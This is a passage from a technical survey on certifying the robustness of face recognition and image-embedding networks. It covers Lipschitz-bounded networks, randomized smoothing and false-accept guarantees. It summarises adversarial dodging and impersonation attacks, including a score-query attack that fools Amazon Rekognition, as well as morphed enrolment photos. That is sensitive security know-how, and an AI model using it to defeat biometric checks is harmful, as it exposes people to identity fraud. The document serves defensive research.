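| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

LipSim gives up a lot of accuracy on unchanged images, where DreamSim agrees with people 96.2% of the time and guessing would score 50%. An attack with an ℓ₂ radius of 2 reduced DreamSim's score to 0.9% and LipSim's to 72.2%.

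The certificates guarantee much less robustness than the attacks suggest. The version trained with a margin of 0.2 scored 79.8% under attack at a radius of 1, but only 11.2% of its judgements had a certificate at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Discarding the length of z may explain part of this gap, and a stronger attack might close some of it.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also tried LipSim on image retrieval, with 500 photos. They show examples in which attacked queries still find similar pictures, but they report certified scores only for the choice between two images.

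### How accurate are these networks now?

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this approach to two billion parameters. The network keeps its matrices orthogonal during training and replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some features to neighbouring positions in the image. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes shifts a natural choice.

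These are their best results for each dataset, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

A version trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, while the best earlier network in the comparison had 18.8% and 14.2%. Progress has been fast, but ordinary ImageNet classifiers passed 57% accuracy long ago.

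The radii are also tiny. An ℓ₂ change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. Panum and colleagues attacked their embedding models with a radius 28 times as large. Randomized smoothing had already certified a larger share of ImageNet photos at 127/255, though its guarantees hold only with high probability.

Training on more images raises certified accuracy, but at a diminishing rate. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

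Transformers are a bigger obstacle for modern embedding models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. If a token with the value q attends to two others with the values t and −t, the output is t·tanh(qt). Its slope at q = 0 is t², which grows without bound as t increases. Some researchers have replaced attention with versions with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipSim avoids the problem by training a convolutional network to imitate transformers.

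Nobody seems to have published a face recogniser with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1. Replacing LipNeXt's last layer with a gallery would be easy, but the resulting model's accuracy on people not in the training data is unknown. Hu and colleagues leave training on large sets of image–text pairs, like those used for CLIP, to future work.

### A measured constant proves nothing

For an existing face recogniser, the largest embedding movement observed after adding random noise to some photos is likely to underestimate L, because noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose.

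If the network is nearly linear around the photo, a constant measured with random noise is typically about 194 times too small for the similarity to one anchor. An attacker moves all 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 crop in the direction of the gradient, while random noise of the same length typically has a component in that direction of only 1/√37,632, or 1/194, of its length. The largest of 255 measurements would be around three times a typical one, which is still about 65 times too small. For the movement of the whole 512-number embedding, a typical measurement is too small by a factor of 9 to 194, depending on how evenly the network stretches different directions.

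In *Envisage*, a paper on simulating nose surgery, Agarwal and Bhrany (2026) measured ArcFace's Lipschitz constant from 255 noisy images and found a median of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and a maximum of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per unit of pixel change. They used the 95th percentile to calculate an "upper bound" on how far an edit can shift the similarity score, although 5% of their measurements were above that percentile.

Training on noise has the same limitation. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add noise to each training image and penalise the network if the embedding moves by more than L times the length of the noise. Their theorem divides a safe distance in the embedding space by L to get a safe distance in the input space, and their anchors are embeddings of learned example images. Under a PGD attack on MNIST, the resulting model kept 52.9% accuracy,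 while models trained without the penalty got nearly every prediction wrong. This is useful evidence of robustness, but Khan and colleagues rightly call it empirical rather than certified, because the penalty checks only the sampled points.

Even when a Lipschitz constant comes from a proper proof, its computed value depends on the software. The power method, a common algorithm for finding the largest stretch of a matrix, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach from above. They also describe an audit that found flaws in GloRo, an earlier certifier. These flaws let GloRo certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, despite adversarial examples within that radius. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic and approximate matrix exponentials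 during training, then restores orthogonality once per pass through the data. A certificate for such a network should therefore use a constant checked on the final stored weights, with an allowance for rounding.

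## What would a certificate tell the operator of a face recognition system?

A certificate would guarantee that no change below a stated size to one particular photo can alter the system's decision. This matters because changes too small to see can fool ordinary face recognition networks. But the certificate would not cover many other problems, including new glasses, computer-generated faces and mistakes on unaltered photos.

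### How small a change is enough?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, attacked 15 face recognition networks, including public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. They used pairs of photos from LFW and gave each network the threshold that worked best on unaltered pairs. A dodging attack changes a photo so that it no longer matches the person it shows, and an impersonation attack makes it match somebody else. With full access to each network, they searched for the smallest change that succeeded on each pair.

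For ArcFace, the median ℓ∞ change was 1.5 brightness steps for dodging and 1.2 for impersonation. Across all 15 networks, the medians ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 steps for dodging and from 0.8 to 1.4 for impersonation. Some of these changes are smaller than an ordinary image file can store, so an attacker who has to submit a file may need slightly larger ones.

The strongest ℓ₂ attack in these results needed a median change of about 0.49 to impersonate someone to ArcFace, after we convert the units to a 112 × 112 crop with pixel values from 0 to 1. A sound verifier could therefore certify at most about half of ArcFace's original rejections in those comparisons at that radius.

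Adversarial training raised the median ℓ∞ change to about ten steps or more, but accuracy on unaltered pairs fell to between 85% and 91%, compared with over 99% for most ordinary networks.

Attackers with full access needed a smaller change for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 networks. Yang and colleagues write that impersonation is harder, which may be true of attacks transferred from another network. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, also found impersonation easier, in a system with 160 × 160 crops, 512-number embeddings and a cosine threshold of 0.227. In a test on 400 pairs that the system had judged correctly, changes of at most 1.3 brightness steps made it accept 82.5% of the pairs showing different people and reject 49.5% of those showing the same person.

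The threshold helps explain the difference. Before the attack, photos of the same person had an average similarity of 0.607, and photos of different people had an average of −0.009. To cross the threshold, an impersonator had to raise the score by 0.24 on average, while someone dodging recognition had to lower it by 0.38. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

### Do stricter thresholds stop impersonation?

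*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone who knows neither the target network's weights nor the enrolled person's face, but can submit 100 photos and see a score for how similar each one is to that person. The attack uses these scores to estimate the enrolled embedding, then generates an artificial face with a similar embedding.

They tested it on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service whose confidence scores run from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. These are the percentages of successful impersonations on three sets of face photos:

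| Photos | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.9 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| CFP-FP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| AgeDB | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |

When they reran an earlier attack with the same number of queries, it succeeded on only 0.3% of LFW faces at the strictest threshold. They also attacked three open-source networks without using the networks' weights, at thresholds meant to allow one false match per million comparisons. Success rates on LFW ranged from 33% to 89%.

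To a human, the generated faces do not look like the people they impersonate. They are also far from any photo the operator might have certified, so no certificate rules them out. At a cosine threshold of 0.52, the system accepts any image whose embedding is within 59 degrees of Ana's anchor.

Other defences are more relevant here. The operator can hide the similarity scores, although insiders may still see them. Kim and colleagues submitted their images directly to the software, so a check for a live person at the camera might stop the attack. The attack's success rate was only 0.13% against one experimental network designed to stay accurate at stricter thresholds.

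### One certificate, term by term

Suppose the operator has a certificate for one of Ana's photos, x₀, at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. It establishes that

(o − õ)·z(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 0.14 and every rival anchor õ

where o is Ana's anchor and z(x) is the network's output for the crop x. The proof covers:

- one aligned crop, x₀, and not Ana's face in general
- one gallery, because another anchor could be closer than Ana's
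- one norm and one radius, with no guarantee just outside the ball
- one version of the network, because retraining or compressing it changes z

If the system also has a threshold, the operator needs a proof of the cone condition as well.

Ana will never present exactly the same photo again, so a certificate for an old photo does not directly protect her next visit. The operator can certify a large set of test photos and use the share that passes to estimate how often similar photos will resist attack. The operator can instead compute a certificate for each photo when it arrives. If an attacker made the new photo by changing an honest one by at most 0.14, the honest photo lies inside the ball around the new one, so the system gives both the same name and the change has no effect on the result. The guard could check the identity card of anyone whose photo does not get a certificate.

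Certifying each photo as it arrives has to be fast. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one pass per photo, but smoothing may need 100,000. At ArcFace's 15 milliseconds per photo, 100,000 passes would take 25 minutes without parallel processing.

Attackers could also exploit errors in the certifier itself, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). They wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in tools for proving code correct.

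### What lies outside the ball?

Everyday changes to a photo are much larger than 0.14. The table gives rough ℓ₂ lengths for a 112 × 112 colour crop:

| Change | ℓ₂ length | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every value becomes one brightness step lighter | 0.76 | 5 |
| The crop shifts by one pixel, and neighbouring values differ by 5 steps | 3.8 | 27 |
| Every value becomes ten steps lighter | 7.6 | 54 |
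| Glasses cover 5% of the crop and change those values by 100 steps | 17 | 120 |

The shift in the second row could come from the software that finds the face. A small change to the full camera image might move the crop by a pixel, which takes it outside the ball. Mahmoudifar altered photos only after detection and alignment, and a certificate for a crop likewise covers only changes made after those steps. To cover the whole system, a verifier would also have to prove which crops the detector can produce.

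*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) examined nine face recognition systems under eight kinds of change: ℓ₂ perturbations, ℓ∞ perturbations, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, ageing and changes of pose. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose but the least robust to glasses, so robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to another.

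Their method tests every system on the same set of altered photos instead of running a new attack on each one, which makes testing about 200 times faster. Its scores correlated closely with those from PGD (0.90 to 0.99). But developers can train for a known test, a weakness that a valid certificate does not have. After the researchers trained one system on the published photos, its score for glasses rose from 0% to 98%, then fell to 52% on a fresh selection of photos.

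The certificate treats the anchors as fixed, so it doesn't account for an altered enrolment photo. If a man enrols under Ana's name with a photo that blends her face with his, both may match the resulting anchor, and the certificate would cover his match as well as hers. An operator can allow for a small error in one anchor. Moving it by a distance η changes the normalised score (o − õ)·z̄ by at most η, so the label is safe if that score stays above η throughout the ball. But a blended photo could move the anchor much further than a small error would.

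Mahmoudifar's system wrongly accepted 8.3% of unaltered pairs showing different people. A certificate for one of those pairs would only guarantee that the system still wrongly accepts the pair after any alteration within the certified limit.

### Can a certificate cover glasses or a turned head?

A certificate can cover changes to a face's pose, age, gender, smile or glasses if someone describes those changes mathematically. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* does this with StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a list of 512 numbers. Shifting those numbers in certain directions makes these changes. The researchers judged by eye how far they could go in each direction before the face seemed to belong to someone else.

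In a gallery of 100,000 artificial people, a PGD attack within these limits reduced ArcFace's accuracy to 84.9% and that of two versions of FaceNet to 76.9% and 71.0%. Changing the glasses was the most effective method against all three networks. An attack that looked for the smallest successful change found only three failures within the limits for ArcFace, while PGD found about 750 among the same 5,000 faces.

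The researchers computed the certificate by adding noise along the five directions and averaging the network's outputs. The resulting guarantee covers a region of combined changes in pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. They call the certified accuracy within their limits "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the networks. The low accuracy doesn't establish this, because failing to certify a face doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, and the averaged model is different from the one they attacked. The guarantee also covers only faces that StyleGAN can generate, so certifying a real photo of Ana would first require finding a matching list of 512 numbers.

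*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use a face generator. For each photo, the method finds the 500 most similar photos in a dataset and measures how those 500 differ from one another. It then adds more noise in the directions where the differences are large. The usual smoothing theorem gives a certified region that is long in those directions and short in the others.

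The method was tested on deciding whether a person is smiling. At a noise setting of σ = 0.5, it gave correct and certified answers for 92% of 100 CelebA photos, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. But these percentages do not refer to regions of the same size, because σ sets the noise on every pixel value in ordinary smoothing and multiplies the local variation between photos in this method.

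The method would be harder to use for recognizing identity. The photos most similar to Ana's may show other people, so moving along some of the certified directions could change who is in the picture. An operator would need many photos of Ana to separate the normal variation among them from the differences between people.

The shape of the noise also depends on the photo. The proof keeps that shape fixed while the photo changes, but a system at the door would calculate a new one for each arrival. An honest photo and its altered version could then get different names even if one lies inside the other's certified region, so the earlier argument for certifying on arrival no longer works. The region also allows changes in at most 500 directions, while a crop has 37,632 values. Most pixel attacks, even small ones, would fall outside the region, so the operator would still need an ordinary certificate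 for those.

### What happens as the gallery grows?

If each person has one anchor, certifying an identification in a gallery of N people takes N − 1 half-space tests. Enrolling another person adds a test to every existing certificate, which can reduce the certified radius but never increase it. Removing anyone other than the identified person leaves the certificate valid.

Accuracy under attack also falls as the gallery grows. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* tested the same 5,000 artificial people while increasing the gallery from 5,000 to a million, and accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%.

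Larger galleries also produce more false matches when there is no attack. If the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, comparing a stranger with 1,000 employees produces 0.001 false matches on average. In a gallery of a million people, the average is one per search.

### Can anyone prove this for a real face network?

No one seems to have published a deterministic proof for a face recognition network of the size that companies use. The ArcFace network that Yang and colleagues tested has 43.8 million parameters and 37,632 input values. Both numbers are about twelve times those of the largest CIFAR-100 classifier in the 2026 verification competition.

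Zhang and Sun studied face recognition systems with between 11.6 million and 140 million parameters. For comparison they used CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant from samples and so does not give a proof. They did not use formal verifiers because these tend to return "unknown" or cannot handle large face recognition systems. Even CLEVER took between 70 minutes and nearly eight hours per system for each kind of change.

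*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that most formal methods for neural networks work only on models much smaller than those in practical use. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit, but its guarantee applies only to the smoothed system. An operator who certifies with smoothing and then runs the original network without noise has no certificate for that network's decisions.

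### A guarantee about strangers

A certificate concerns the worst small change to one photo. Operators also want to know how often, on average, the system will accept an unrelated person. They usually estimate this by comparing photos of m different people, which gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and choosing a threshold that only a small share α of the pairs exceed.

Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, explains that this can go wrong because the pairs are not independent. Each person appears in m − 1 of them. Someone who resembles many others can produce many false matches, and the sample may contain no such person. In Khazem's experiments, the usual threshold let the false-accept rate reach 2.87 times its target. A method meant to give a valid upper bound 95% of the time failed in up to 55% of samples.

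Kim and colleagues set their one-in-a-million thresholds this way. They repeatedly sampled 4,096 people. Each sample gives about 8.4 million pairs, but these provide much less information than 8.4 million independent comparisons would.

Khazem's alternative, COVE, also uses the visitor's photo:

1. Add the visitor and the person she claims to be to the m people in the sample. This gives N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 possible pairs.
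2. Rank all the pairs by similarity.
3. Accept the visitor if her pair is among the top αN.

If the visitor is a stranger drawn from the same population, her pair is no more likely than any other to rank among the top k. The chance that it does is therefore at most k/N, which keeps the false-accept rate at or below α. This bound holds for any distribution of similarity scores.

With α at one in a million, COVE can start accepting people once the sample contains 1,413 identities, because N then exceeds a million. At that size, it can accept a visitor only if the visitor's pair is more similar than every other pair. A simple valid method that fixes the threshold in advance, using separate pairs of people, needs about two million identities. Khazem proves that fixed thresholds cannot avoid this kind of limitation without further assumptions.

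The guarantee covers unrelated visitors on average, but not an attacker who alters his photo or picks a victim he resembles. It also holds only if the photos of the visitor and the enrolled person come from the same process as those in the sample. Khazem tested images of products, birds, cars and landmarks, among others, but not faces.

An operator could combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose a stranger's unaltered photo reaches a fixed threshold τ with probability at most α, and a verifier proves that no allowed change to any photo can move a similarity score by more than D. If the operator raises the threshold to τ + D, an altered photo can pass only if the original scored at least τ. The false-accept rate then stays at or below α even if every stranger makes the worst allowed change. The higher threshold also makes the system reject more genuine users.

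### Which certificates fit similar systems?

The same distinctions apply outside face recognition, although the decision rules and likely attacks differ. For models that combine images and text, the changes a certificate covers depend on where the noise is added. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing from class labels to the features that such models use. In one experiment, Niazi and colleagues add noise to CLIP's image embeddings, so that certificate covers changes to the embedding but does not directly cover changes to the image.

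| System | Decision rule | Certificate that fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detection | Closest known login page, often with a threshold | Half-space tests against other brands, plus a cone condition or a vote for the threshold | A page with a new layout |
| Image retrieval | Ranking by distance | Half-space tests for the top result, or a vote on whether an item is in the top ten | Changes to the stored images, unless the proof includes them |
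| Few-shot labelling | Closest class average | Half-space tests if the averages have equal length, or smoothed embeddings | Poor or altered examples |
| Image–text labelling | Closest text embedding | Half-space tests with the text embeddings as anchors, or smoothing for large models | A different wording of the labels |
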